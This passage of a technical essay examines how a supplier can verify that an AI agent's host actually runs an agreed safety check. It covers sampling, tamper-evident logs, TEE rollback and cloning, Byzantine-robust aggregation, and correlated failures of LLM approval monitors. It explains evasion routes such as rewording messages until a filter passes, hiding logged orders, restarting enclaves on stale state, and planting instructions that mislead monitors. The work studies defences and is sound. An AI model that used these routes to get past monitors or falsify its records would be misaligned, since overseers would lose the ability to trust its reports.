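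The alternative is to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) argues that verifiers will still need statistical comparison where providers use different software and hardware. One of its methods gives both runs the same random seed, so two honest runs should choose mostly the same tokens. According to Song, this method distinguishes a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. *TOPLOC* describes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations that takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the project's tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

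Both methods require the verifier to have the model's weights and the full text. They also let A cheat in small ways, because any change that looks like rounding error will pass. For a safety filter, this matters most when a message scores close to the threshold. If the filter blocks anything above 0.5, one honest machine might calculate 0.499 and another 0.501 for the same message. B should treat such a message as blocked, since otherwise A could pick the machine that lets it through.

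### Checking a sample

B can save money by having another firm repeat only some of A's checks, or by demanding proofs for only some of them. If A falsified a share p of its results and B tests k of them at random,

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If A falsified 5% of its results and B tests 60 of them, the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so B catches A about 95% of the time. This holds if each sampled result has the same independent chance of being false and a test always exposes a false one.

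It also assumes that A cannot recognize the tests. If B sent test orders from an address it never used for real business, A could run the check honestly on those and skip it on everything else. B would then never catch A, however many tests it sent. B can prevent this by making test orders look like real ones, or by making A commit to all its results before B chooses which to check, so that A can't change them later.

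FlashProve-Next uses this second approach, but the provider derives the sample by hashing its own commitment. A dishonest provider can keep making new commitments until the sample misses the bad parts. Song allows for 2^64 attempts. If half of the computation is bad, 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^−105, so the chance that any of 2^64 attempts succeeds is at most 2^−41. Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. If the random choice comes from outside, the provider has less room to retry, and 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

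Sampling often misses rare cheating. If A falsifies one result in 1,000, a sample of 60 catches it less than 6% of the time, and B would need about 3,000 tests to reach 95%. Song suggests that a large service could keep costs down by proving 1% of its replies. But A may need to cheat only once, and if B checked only 1% of orders, a single false order for €18,000 would go undetected 99% of the time. To make such cheating unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to exceed about €1.8 million, which a small importer probably couldn't pay. B would do better to test every large order and sample the small ones.

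### A valid proof about a false ledger

None of these methods stops A from giving the check a false ledger. The check does return "passed" on this ledger, so A can produce a sound proof that it does. Two honest firms that repeat the check will get the same answer, and so will a spot check of the order. Song lists false information from outside tools among the things that FlashProve-Next does not protect against.

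A web transcript comes closest to solving this, because it can bring in a record from a server that A doesn't control. But it shows only what the server sent, so if the bank's figures are wrong, the evidence is wrong too. A could also set up a website for a sham customer, post a promise there to pay A €50,000 next week, and get the notary to sign a genuine transcript of it. B therefore has to decide in advance which web addresses it accepts and why it believes what they send.

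A better proof also doesn't improve a weak check. In the test described earlier, a pass from Llama Guard 3 only halved the odds that a message was unsafe, and it would still only halve them if A proved every verdict with an error of 2^−103.

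## Can a verifier tell what the host left out?

Every method so far gives B evidence about a run that A chose to report. Suppose A sends B three orders, each with a valid proof that it passed the check. Those may be the only orders A's agent placed that week, or the agent may also have skipped the check and placed a fourth order with another supplier, bringing A's debts to €115,000. B receives the same three proofs either way, so B can't tell from them which happened.

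Zhao proves this for any sound auditing rule, meaning one that never gives a wrong verdict. If two possible histories produce identical records and a claim is true in only one of them, the rule must answer "undecidable". Signatures and hashes on the three reported orders can't change this, because they are the same whether or not the fourth order exists. VET's notarized transcripts have the same limit.

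A's claim that every order went through the check is easier to refute than to confirm. One genuine invoice from the other supplier would disprove it. To confirm it, B would need records kept by someone other than A that would be certain to include any order placed with that supplier.

### Withheld alarms and chosen results

If B ships only after receiving a pass, it doesn't need to see blocked orders, but it does need to see them if it relies on alarms as a warning. Several blocked orders in a week might mean that A is short of cash, and B can't tell whether a week without alarms had no blocked orders or the host hid them.

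Numbering the verdicts helps B detect omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, gives each monitored channel its own sequence numbers, so an omission leaves a gap. If the check signs its numbered verdicts in a TEE and B receives 41, 42 and 44, B knows that 43 is missing. For this to work, B would need to receive every verdict, including those on orders to other suppliers, perhaps with the names removed. A could also hold back the newest verdict without leaving a gap, so B should demand a report every day, even when nothing has happened. *HANSARD* still has to assume that nothing important happens on channels that nobody monitors.

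A could also run the check many times and report only the best result. This doesn't matter much for the spending rule, because an order that passes on the tenth attempt really is within the limits. It matters for a filter that makes mistakes. Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe messages in the test described earlier. If A rewords an unsafe message five times, and each version has an independent 46% chance of getting through, then

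P(at least one pass) = 1 − 0.54^5 ≈ 95%.

A can then show B a genuine pass. If the check numbers every attempt, B will at least see that this was the fifth.

### What a chained log can reveal

Numbers are useful only if A can't rewrite the list. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing one entry changes every later hash. A witness outside A's control keeps a copy of the latest hash.

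The security chip's toy rule from earlier shows what this achieves. The rule starts at 0, and for each new entry it multiplies the current value by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. A's agent places four orders, for €12,000, €15,000, €9,000 and €18,000, which the log records in thousands of euros as 12, 15, 9 and 18.

| What A did | Value after each entry | Value the witness holds | Do they match? |
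| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logged all four orders | 12, 99, 2, 32 | 32 | Yes |
| Logged all four, then deleted the second and recalculated | 12, 93, 69 | 32 | No |
| Never logged the second order | 12, 93, 69 | 69 | Yes |

The last two logs are identical. The witness exposes the deletion only because it received the value 32 before A deleted anything. If the order never reached the log, the witness has no record that contradicts A's version.

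Designers of these logs acknowledge both limits. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that authorizes an agent's actions from a separate machine. Its hash chain exposes individual edits, but detecting a rewrite of the whole log requires an outside copy of the latest hash. The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its hashes on a blockchain, but it explicitly does not aim to guarantee that the log is complete.

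In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agent harnesses, the programs that call a model, run its tools and write the record of what happened. They added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain verified every time. Even without tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, dropped some of the model's messages from its record in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the record showed that they were missing.

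The researchers then kept a second record outside the harness, covering its traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Anything that appeared only in the outside record had been left out of the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented or changed. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

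That result depends on the operator being honest, but A would control both records. Dai and colleagues therefore checked the outside record against copies that the operator couldn't change, held by the company that supplied the model. All 708 model calls matched exactly. B could ask to see such copies, but they would not cover a second agent that used another account or a model on A's own server.

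### Two copies of the check, or an old save

The €100,000 rule needs a running total of A's debts. Suppose the check keeps this total itself. A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so the check encrypts the total and saves it on A's disk. A can't read or edit the file, but it can keep old versions and decide which one to give back.

*The Forking Way* (2024) describes two ways to exploit this, rollback and cloning. Both split the program's history into branches, which is why researchers call them forking attacks. Suppose A owes €70,000 and wants to place two orders of €18,000 each:

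| What A does | First order | Second order | A's real debts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the check honestly | Total rises to €88,000: passed | Total would be €106,000: blocked | €88,000 |
| Rollback: restarts the check with the old file after the first order | Total rises to €88,000: passed | Total rises from €70,000 to €88,000: passed | €106,000 |
| Cloning: starts two copies from the same file and gives each one order | Total rises to €88,000: passed | Total rises from €70,000 to €88,000: passed | €106,000 |

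The agreed code runs in every case, so all the measurements are correct. A doesn't need a hardware flaw or a device like the one in DDRop, which made live memory stale. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROLLBACCINE* that confidential virtual machines protect memory but not disks, and that a program restarted on old data can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary crash.

Designers often overlook cloning. Briongos, Karame and colleagues examined 72 published designs in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) and found 14 vulnerable, including three that had protection against rollback. SGX lets A start any number of copies of an enclave and gives no way to tell copies on one machine apart. If one copy receives a secret and saves it to disk, the others can read it. Briongos and colleagues had earlier built a tool that lets copies detect each other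 through their effects on the processor's cache, but only on the same machine.

### Counters that only go up

The standard remedy for rollback is a monotonic counter, a number that software can raise but never lower. Whenever the check saves the total, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. If the file contains 41 at the next start but the counter is at 42, the file is old and the check stops.

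The counter can be in a chip on A's server. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured the counters that Intel then offered with SGX, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) gives figures for those in TPMs. Such counters are slow and wear out, so researchers have also spread the job over several machines. In ROTE, enclaves on different machines store one another's counters. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) is a cloud service in which several TEEs hold the latest entry of a ledger and have no command for reverting to an earlier one. ROLLBACCINE copies disk writes to backup machines so that unmodified software can recover its data.

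| Remedy | Measured cost | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGX counter | 80–250 milliseconds per increase; worn out after 1.05 million writes | Removing a battery deletes the counters; unavailable in the cloud |
| TPM counter | About 10 increases per second; worn out after 300,000 to 1.4 million writes | Slow, and wears out |
| ROTE | 1–2 milliseconds per update on a local network | Resetting the whole group erases the history |
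| Nimble | About 3 milliseconds with storage in memory, 30 with Microsoft's Azure Table | The provider can refuse to run it |
| ROLLBACCINE | Up to 19% in most tests, but far more in a mail-server test | Needs backup machines |

The SGX counter would wear out in about three days at four updates a second, which rules it out for a busy database. B's check would take more than 140 years to wear it out at 20 orders a day. B's main problem is that A has the machine and could remove the battery, so B should treat a missing counter as a failure and accept a fresh start only after A's bank and suppliers have confirmed the opening total.

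Replicated counters protect B only if A doesn't own all the machines that run them. If A did, it could restart every machine at once and reset the counters to zero. B and A's other suppliers could each run one of the machines to prevent this. A shared ledger such as Nimble can also help against cloning. If two copies of the check both try to write entry 42, the ledger accepts only one. A might still start a second copy with a new ledger, so all the suppliers have to agree on which ledger to accept.

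These remedies can also hinder honest users. If A's server crashes after raising the counter but before saving the file, the next start looks like a rollback. Angel and colleagues handle this by saving the new state before raising the counter and letting the program finish the interrupted update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* points out that operators sometimes have a good reason to return to an older state, for instance after a bug has corrupted their data. Its system, Rebound, allows this if an agreed policy authorizes it.

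### Making the goods depend on the check

None of this stops A from copying its agent to another server and running it without the check. The code that uses the counter never starts, so the counter has no effect.

B can still protect itself because it controls the components A wants. If B refuses every order that lacks a valid report, A's unchecked agent will receive no components, however many orders it sends. B doesn't need to know that the second agent exists.

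Keys can work the same way as goods. In the talk *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs*, Vara Larsen (2026) proposes storing a disk's passphrase with an outside service that releases it only after verifying the machine's identity. A could start an altered virtual machine, but that machine couldn't read the disk. B could likewise give only the measured check the key to its ordering system. The key should expire quickly, because B can't make A's server forget it, and a flaw in the hardware might expose it.

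For actions that involve neither B's goods nor B's keys, Zhao recommends sending anything consequential through a component that the agent doesn't control, such as a mail gateway, and having that component keep its own record. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the gateway's record lists four. B could rely on the gateway only if an outside firm ran it. Even then, B would learn only about emails that went through it.

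This approach covers harms that have to go through B, such as misuse of B's goods, credit or computer systems. It can't prevent what A does elsewhere. A's agent could buy from suppliers that don't ask for a pass, send fraudulent emails to A's customers, or misuse data already on A's server. A could also run an openly available model there for any purpose without a key from anyone.

B can only partly enforce the debt limit. It can refuse to add to A's debts, but it can't stop other suppliers from doing so after B has shipped. If all of A's main suppliers required a pass based on the same ledger, they could enforce the €100,000 limit on the credit they give, but not on a loan from a bank outside the arrangement. B could also set a separate limit on what A owes B, which it can enforce from its own books whatever A's server reports.

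### Accounting for everything a site computes

Governments that agree to limit AI development would have a harder time than B, because a forbidden training run may never need anything from the other side. Researchers have therefore proposed accounting for all the computing at a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared work into showing that known data centres do only what their owners declare and showing that there are no hidden ones.

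For a known data centre, inspectors could compare the hours its chips were active with the hours that the declared work needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization).

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and it can range from below 1% to around 90%. Suppose a site was active for 100,000 chip-hours and its declared work would fill them all at 40% utilization. If the operator secretly reached 50%, the declared work took only 80,000 chip-hours and left 20,000 for undeclared work. Inspectors could assume 50% to be safe, but an honest operator that reached only 40% would then be unable to account for a fifth of its chip-hours.

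A verifier can't rule out hidden computation by metering electricity alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could fail to exclude on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared type of work. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) With the strongest extra restrictions on the operator, the bound fell to 5.9%, equivalent to about 590 chips at a site with 10,000.

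In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that totals reveal too little and proposes recording each piece of work. Devices on the network cables would hash all traffic between machines and give the hashes to the inspectors, who could later demand the data behind a random sample. The inspectors would notice if a device stopped sending hashes. They would also have to monitor the building continuously, because Cankaya doesn't expect seals and cameras alone to stop a capable state from tampering with the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a similar method and leaves hidden sites outside its scope.

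Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that verifying compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more doubtful, partly because rerunning a sample of the work requires a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical measures until research advances, and suggest adding whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need less preparation. The evidence that inspectors could find hidden sites is also weak. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that they could detect a site equivalent to 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, but acknowledges that this figure comes from a single analysis and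 that active concealment needs more study.

B couldn't use these methods on A even if they worked perfectly. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for thousands of chips running for months, but a second purchasing agent could run on a laptop and use a model hosted by another company.

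## Can reports from many devices be trusted when some hosts lie?

B can't see everything A's agent does, but A may not be the only firm running the agreed check. Suppose ten firms run it, each on its own device, and each device reports monthly how many unsafe actions the check found per thousand. B wants to know the usual rate so it can decide how much credit to offer customers who use the check.

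Each host operator can falsify its own report. An operator that wants to look careful might report 0, and one that wants to discredit the check might report 1,000. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, meaning it may send any false or inconsistent message and may collude with others. B doesn't know which of the n hosts are Byzantine, so it assumes that at most f are and looks for a method that works whichever ones they are.

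### Agreeing on what a device reported

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined generals camped around a city who must agree on one plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. If the general who sends an order is loyal, every other loyal general must follow it. If the sender is a traitor, the loyal generals must still all do the same thing.

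Suppose B and another supplier, C, have agreed to cut off A's credit together or not at all. A tells B that its rate is 3 and tells C that it is 40. When B asks C what A said, C answers "40". B can't tell whether A sent two different numbers or sent 3 to both and C is lying. B should use 3 if C is lying, so it has to use 3 in both cases. By the same reasoning, C has to use 40, and the two suppliers end up acting differently. If one of three participants may lie, no procedure can guarantee both that the honest ones agree and that they use an honest sender's number.

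Adding a fourth participant, D, solves the problem. A sends its number to all three suppliers, the suppliers tell one another what they received, and each takes the median of its three numbers. If D is the liar, B holds 3, 3 and whatever D made up, so its median is 3. If A is the liar, the suppliers are all honest and hold the same three numbers, so they get the same median.

In general, reaching agreement despite f liars requires at least 3f + 1 participants. The original method repeats the exchange once for each possible liar, so it takes 3,609 messages to agree on one number when three of the ten participants are liars.

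Signatures make this much easier. If A has to sign its reports, B and C can compare the signed 3 with the signed 40 and prove that A contradicted itself. Lamport and colleagues showed that with signatures nobody can forge, the honest participants can agree no matter how many others lie.

But they can agree on something false. If A signs "0" and sends it to everyone, all the suppliers will use 0 even if A's real rate is 40. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees only that everyone uses the same input, which may be meaningless if it came from a faulty device. Estimating the true rate is a separate task. In *AutoPilot* (2026), a system that tunes an agreement protocol while it runs, nodes first agree on one certified set of measurements and then take medians of some of them.

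If B alone collects the reports and acts on them, it can skip the agreement step. A simple majority of honest devices is then enough, because if fewer than half of the reported numbers are false, the median lies within the range of the honest ones.

### Ten devices, three liars

Suppose seven honest devices report 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 unsafe actions per thousand, an average of 3.86. The other three report 0 or 1,000. B can combine the ten reports by taking the mean, the median, or a trimmed mean, which drops the three lowest and three highest reports and averages the remaining four.

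| False reports | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 302.7 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| 0, 1,000, 1,000 | 202.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1,000 | 102.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 2.7 | 3 | 3 |

Robust aggregation combines reports so that a limited number of false ones can move the result only a limited distance. The median and the trimmed mean are both examples. Three lying hosts can move either of them less than 1 away from the honest average, but can move the mean almost 300 away.

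The last row is probably the most realistic, since an operator usually has more reason to hide unsafe actions than to invent them. The mean does only slightly worse than the median in that row because a rate can't go below zero. A cap on reports would limit the damage from hosts that report too many unsafe actions. If B rejected any report above 50, one liar in ten could move the mean by at most 5.

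The trimmed mean works only if B trims enough. If three devices falsely report 1,000 and B drops only two reports from each end, one false report remains and the result is about 170. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) proves that underestimating the number of liars can make the result arbitrarily wrong.

The breakdown point is the share of false reports at which a rule loses its guarantee. It is zero for the mean, since one liar can move the mean without limit if B sets no cap, and one half for the median. No rule can do better than the median without extra information, because once half the reports are false, they can look as credible as the honest ones.

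### The alarm that a robust rule discards

Now suppose that all ten operators are honest. One device reports 40 unsafe actions per thousand, perhaps because an attacker has hijacked its agent, and the other nine report none. The mean is 4, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so B would miss the unsafe actions by using either of these robust rules.

B can't solve this by combining the numbers more cleverly. It would receive the same nine reports of 0 and one of 40 if one operator had invented the 40. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which analyses networks of monitors, points out that a robust rule has to discard the most informative-looking reports because those are the ones an adversary would forge. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of language models that work from different evidence, where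 an honest model can be an outlier because it had evidence the others lacked.

Robust rules can also be slower to detect a problem that many devices notice. According to the analysis of monitoring networks, if the reports follow a bell curve, detecting a change takes about 57% longer on average with the median than with the mean.

B should therefore use the median to estimate the usual rate and handle alarms separately. It could ignore alarms until four devices raise one, since at least one of the four must be honest if at most three lie. This would work for a fault that affects many devices at once, but it would miss the hijacked agent. For a single alarm, B has to investigate the device, for instance by asking for the blocked orders and comparing them with suppliers' records.

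Reports would be easier to trust if several devices observed the same events. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by AI models, recommends assuming that some robots in a fleet are compromised, and lists quorums of independent sensors among the subjects that need research. Two robots in the same corridor can confirm that a door is open, but nobody else saw what A's agent did on A's server.

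B also has to decide how to treat a missing report. In model training, the server may treat a missing contribution as zero. Doing the same with safety reports would let an operator hide a problem by not reporting, so B should count a device that sends no report as a possible liar.

### Krum, step by step

Each device might report many numbers, such as a count for each type of unsafe action. Most research on combining such lists when some devices lie comes from machine learning, where the lists are far longer. Several computers, called workers, train a model together. Each worker calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that should reduce its errors. A central server combines the gradients, usually by averaging them, and updates the model.

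Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no such average can withstand even one Byzantine worker, whatever weights the server gives to the workers. Suppose the server calculates

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where V₁ to Vₙ are the workers' lists and none of the weights λ is zero. If the last worker wants the result to be U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

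The other terms cancel, so F equals U. For example, the seven honest reports above add up to 27. To make the average 50, an eighth device would report 8 × 50 − 27 = 373. It has to know or guess what the others sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers know this.

Another idea is to choose the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This fails when two or more liars cooperate. Suppose three of ten devices lie, with two reporting 1,000 and the third reporting 225. The false values raise the average of all ten reports to about 225. The report nearest the average always has the smallest sum, so the server chooses the third liar's report.

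Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, prevents this by ignoring distant reports:

1. For each report, calculate the squared distance to every other report.
2. Keep only the n − f − 2 smallest distances. With ten devices and three liars, that means five.
3. Add these up to get the report's score.
4. Choose the report with the lowest score. If several tie, choose the one from the device with the lowest identification number.

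Suppose the three liars all report 1,000. The scores are then:

| Report | Five smallest squared distances | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 11 |
| 6 | 1, 4, 4, 9, 9 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0, 0, and three of almost a million each | 2,970,077 |

Krum returns either 3 or 4. The liars support one another, but each needs five close neighbours and has only two.

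Krum needs more than 2f + 2 devices to tolerate f liars, so ten devices can tolerate three liars but not four. Its proof also assumes that the honest devices draw their data independently from the same source and that their gradients don't vary too much. Krum may still select a liar's report, but only one that is close to honest reports.

### How much error can the liars cause?

Researchers now usually compare these rules by a property called (f, κ)-robustness. Let S be any group of n − f reports, and let m be their average. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set of reports and every such group,

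‖F − m‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − m‖² over the reports xᵢ in S).

In other words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest reports. The condition has to hold for every group because nobody knows which group is honest. A smaller κ is better, but κ can't be less than f/(n − 2f).

The lost alarm shows why κ has a minimum. Suppose B receives one 40 and nine 0s and allows for one liar. The nine 0s might be the honest reports, and they agree exactly, so the rule has to return 0. But the honest reports might instead be the 40 and eight of the 0s. Their average is 4.44, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 19.8, and their variance is 158. κ must therefore be at least 19.8/158, or 1/8, which is f/(n − 2f) for ten devices and one liar. The minimum rises to 3/4 for three liars and 2 for four, and with five no finite κ is possible.

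Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ for which it satisfies this condition. They give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This rule averages several of the reports with the best Krum scores, and practitioners had preferred it to Krum for years without a proof. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, list bounds for other rules. With ten devices and three liars, the formulas give:

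| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.75 | 12.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.75 | 7.9 |
| Krum | 1.3 | 10.2 |
| MultiKrum, averaging seven reports | 3 | 7.8 |

These guarantees are loose. The honest reports in the example have a variance of 1.55, so a κ of 7.9 guarantees only that the trimmed mean will be within 3.5 of the honest average, but the three liars couldn't move it by more than 0.9. Bareilles and colleagues also show that some earlier bounds researchers had called tight were not.

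Allowing for too many liars also makes the best achievable κ worse. Chen and colleagues show that if B prepares for f′ liars and there are really f, no rule can have a κ below f′/(n − f − f′). Preparing for four liars when there are three raises this minimum from 0.75 to 1.33. Some 2026 rules depend less on guessing the number of liars well. Wang and colleagues find that their rule still works if the server always assumes about half the participants are lying, and *DeFSM* (2026) uses a rule that doesn't need the number in advance.

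### When honest devices differ

An agent that orders components and one that answers customers' emails may have very different rates of unsafe actions, even if both operators are honest. Such differences make false reports harder to detect.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how differences between workers lower the breakdown point in model training. They assume that the honest workers' gradients gᵢ, with average g, satisfy

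average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖g‖².

Here G (a number, like B in this formula) covers differences that remain even when the average gradient is zero, and B covers differences that grow with the average. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The limit on the share of liars is the usual one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1, and one sixth if B is 2. Ten workers could then include at most four liars, three liars or one liar, respectively.

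The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the server but have different groups of honest workers. Any model the server chooses will be a poor one in at least one of the two. Below the limit, some error is still unavoidable, in proportion to

G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

With three liars among ten workers, raising B from 0 to 1 increases this minimum fourfold.

Algorithms can do better in practice than the older theory suggested. Allouah and colleagues tested seven honest and three Byzantine workers on a simple prediction task, giving each honest worker a single, different data point. A trimmed mean withstood four known kinds of attack when the reports first went through nearest neighbour mixing. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) describes this step, which replaces each report with the average of its n − f nearest reports, including itself.

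Wang and colleagues note that mixing reports is known to guarantee an improvement only when fewer than about one in nine participants lie. Another method averages random pairs of reports before applying a robust rule. This can halve the share of liars needed to break the rule, from 50% to 25%, because each liar may spoil a different pair.

Collecting more data also helps, up to a point. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows that for regression, a basic form of prediction, the equivalent of B² shrinks in proportion to the amount of fresh data each worker uses per round. More data removes differences due to chance, but not differences in what the workers are trying to measure. Likewise, a device that reports on 10,000 actions gives a steadier rate than one that reports on 100, but the rates for purchasing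 agents and email agents will still differ. B could compare purchasing agents only with one another, though two liars would then be enough to control a group of three.

Almost all of this work concerns model training, not safety reports. Among the few exceptions, *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) applies medians and trimmed means to evaluators' scores for language models' answers when some evaluators are malicious. The mathematics of averages also applies to safety reports, but the priorities differ. Losing one honest gradient usually does little harm to training because the next round brings another, whereas one discarded safety report may be the only sign of a serious incident.

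Firms may also refuse to share their incident counts. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find an approximate median without revealing individual values. The participants jointly count how many values are at or below a chosen number, without revealing whose values those are. They add random noise to each count for privacy, then raise or lower the number, halving the range each time. If rates run from 0 to 1,000, ten rounds are enough to find the median to within about one unit. The researchers tested the system with up to a million simulated participants. It tolerates Byzantine participants if they make up less than a quarter of the total, and it assumes that each participant has an authenticated identity.

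### One operator posing as many

That last assumption matters because A could register imaginary devices. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Suppose the pool contains the seven honest devices, and A adds eight imaginary ones that all report 0. Eight of the 15 reports are now false, and the median is 0. The number of lying operators is still within the limit, but the median is calculated over devices.

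Fake accounts can still corrupt the result when devices are chosen at random. *DeFSM* randomly draws the participants that process each round's updates from a registered pool, so an adversary can't choose which of its accounts take part, but it can register more of them. If 30% of a large pool is fake, about 15% of random groups of ten will contain at least five fakes, enough to defeat the median.

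A pool therefore has to make identities hard to obtain. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies SAGA, a service that registers AI agents and enforces their owners' rules about who may contact them. SAGA requires each user to prove their identity through an outside service and allows each person only one account. A user can own several agents, so a pool built on SAGA should count users rather than agents. If SAGA's operator skips the identity check, unidentified users can enter, and the operator may have to verify everyone again to find them.

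B would most naturally count reports by firm. It could accept one report per customer, however many devices the customer has, and refuse reports from firms it has never traded with. A could still set up shell companies, but each would need a trading history with B.

Hardware attestation keys can also serve as identities. If each processor has its own key and B counts each key once, A has to buy another processor for every extra report. This fails if many devices share a key, as some older Android phones do, because B then can't tell a thousand phones from one phone that reports a thousand times.

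It also fails if A has stolen keys, which researchers have extracted by several methods. Someone with keys from 20 processors can submit reports from 20 machines that don't exist. Someone who steals an honest device's signing key can sign reports as that device, which breaks the assumption that let Lamport and colleagues tolerate any number of liars. Revoking a key removes a false device from later reports, but B would have to recalculate the earlier ones.

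### Honest monitors that fail together

Even if the number of liars is limited, many devices can make the same honest mistake. Zanolini (2026) studied this in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, using monitors that decide whether an AI agent may pay an invoice. A monitor counts as "fooled" if it runs its intended code but reaches the wrong verdict.

The main experiment had twelve monitors because each of four small language models read three sources separately: the invoice email, the company's record of the supplier, and the supplier's website. Zanolini set the hypotheses and success criteria before collecting the data.

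Every attack that reliably got monitors to approve a fraud came through one source and fooled only the monitors that read it. Three monitors that read the same forged invoice therefore provide, in effect, only one independent check. Attacks that made monitors block a correct payment depended instead on whether a model followed instructions planted in its data, so they could affect monitors reading any source.

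Counting votes can't always deal with both problems. Suppose a forged source can fool all four monitors that read it. A safe vote must then require at least five approvals. But if a planted note causes three of the four models to block a correct payment, only the three monitors that use the fourth model will approve it, and the payment will fail the vote. A rule that requires approvals based on at least two sources would let it through, because those three monitors each read a different source.

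In the experiment, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, and was equally safe. However, it failed the worst-case test because, under one attack, only monitors of a single source would approve a correct payment. Those monitors would also approve a fraud if someone forged their source, so no rule using only these twelve monitors could handle both attacks. Adding a conventional program that compared the payment's details with the company's record solved this for the attacks tested. Persuasive text has no effect on such a program, though a forged record can still make it give the wrong result.

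In tests that were not planned in advance, three better models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) ignored planted notes in all but one case, but forged sources still misled them. All the payments were synthetic, and Zanolini warns that where no attack succeeded, the result applies only to the attacks tried.

B's ten devices are open to the same kind of failure because they all run the same check. If the check has a bug, all ten may honestly report 0 while their agents do the same unsafe thing. If one firm then installs a different check and finds 40 unsafe actions per thousand, taking the median will discard the only correct report. B would learn more from three devices with independently written checks than from a hundred that run the same check.

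### Replicating the service that governs agents

Byzantine agreement can also protect a service that many agents rely on. Someone who controls SAGA's servers can register false users, let a forbidden agent make contact, or pretend to have revoked a dangerous one. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 such attacks and compared three defences:

| Defence | How it works | Throughput kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
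| Full replication | Several copies of the service must agree on each operation | About 1% |
| Monitoring | Trusted software compares requests and replies with changes in the database | About 95% |
| Auditing | Users send requests for which they know the right answer | About 85% |

Full replication is the only one of the three that prevents false results instead of detecting them afterwards. It requires 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f faulty ones, and the number of messages often grows with the square of the number of copies. The speed tests replicated only the database, which accounts for most of the overhead. Replication doesn't stop a dishonest host from leaking the private data in its copy.

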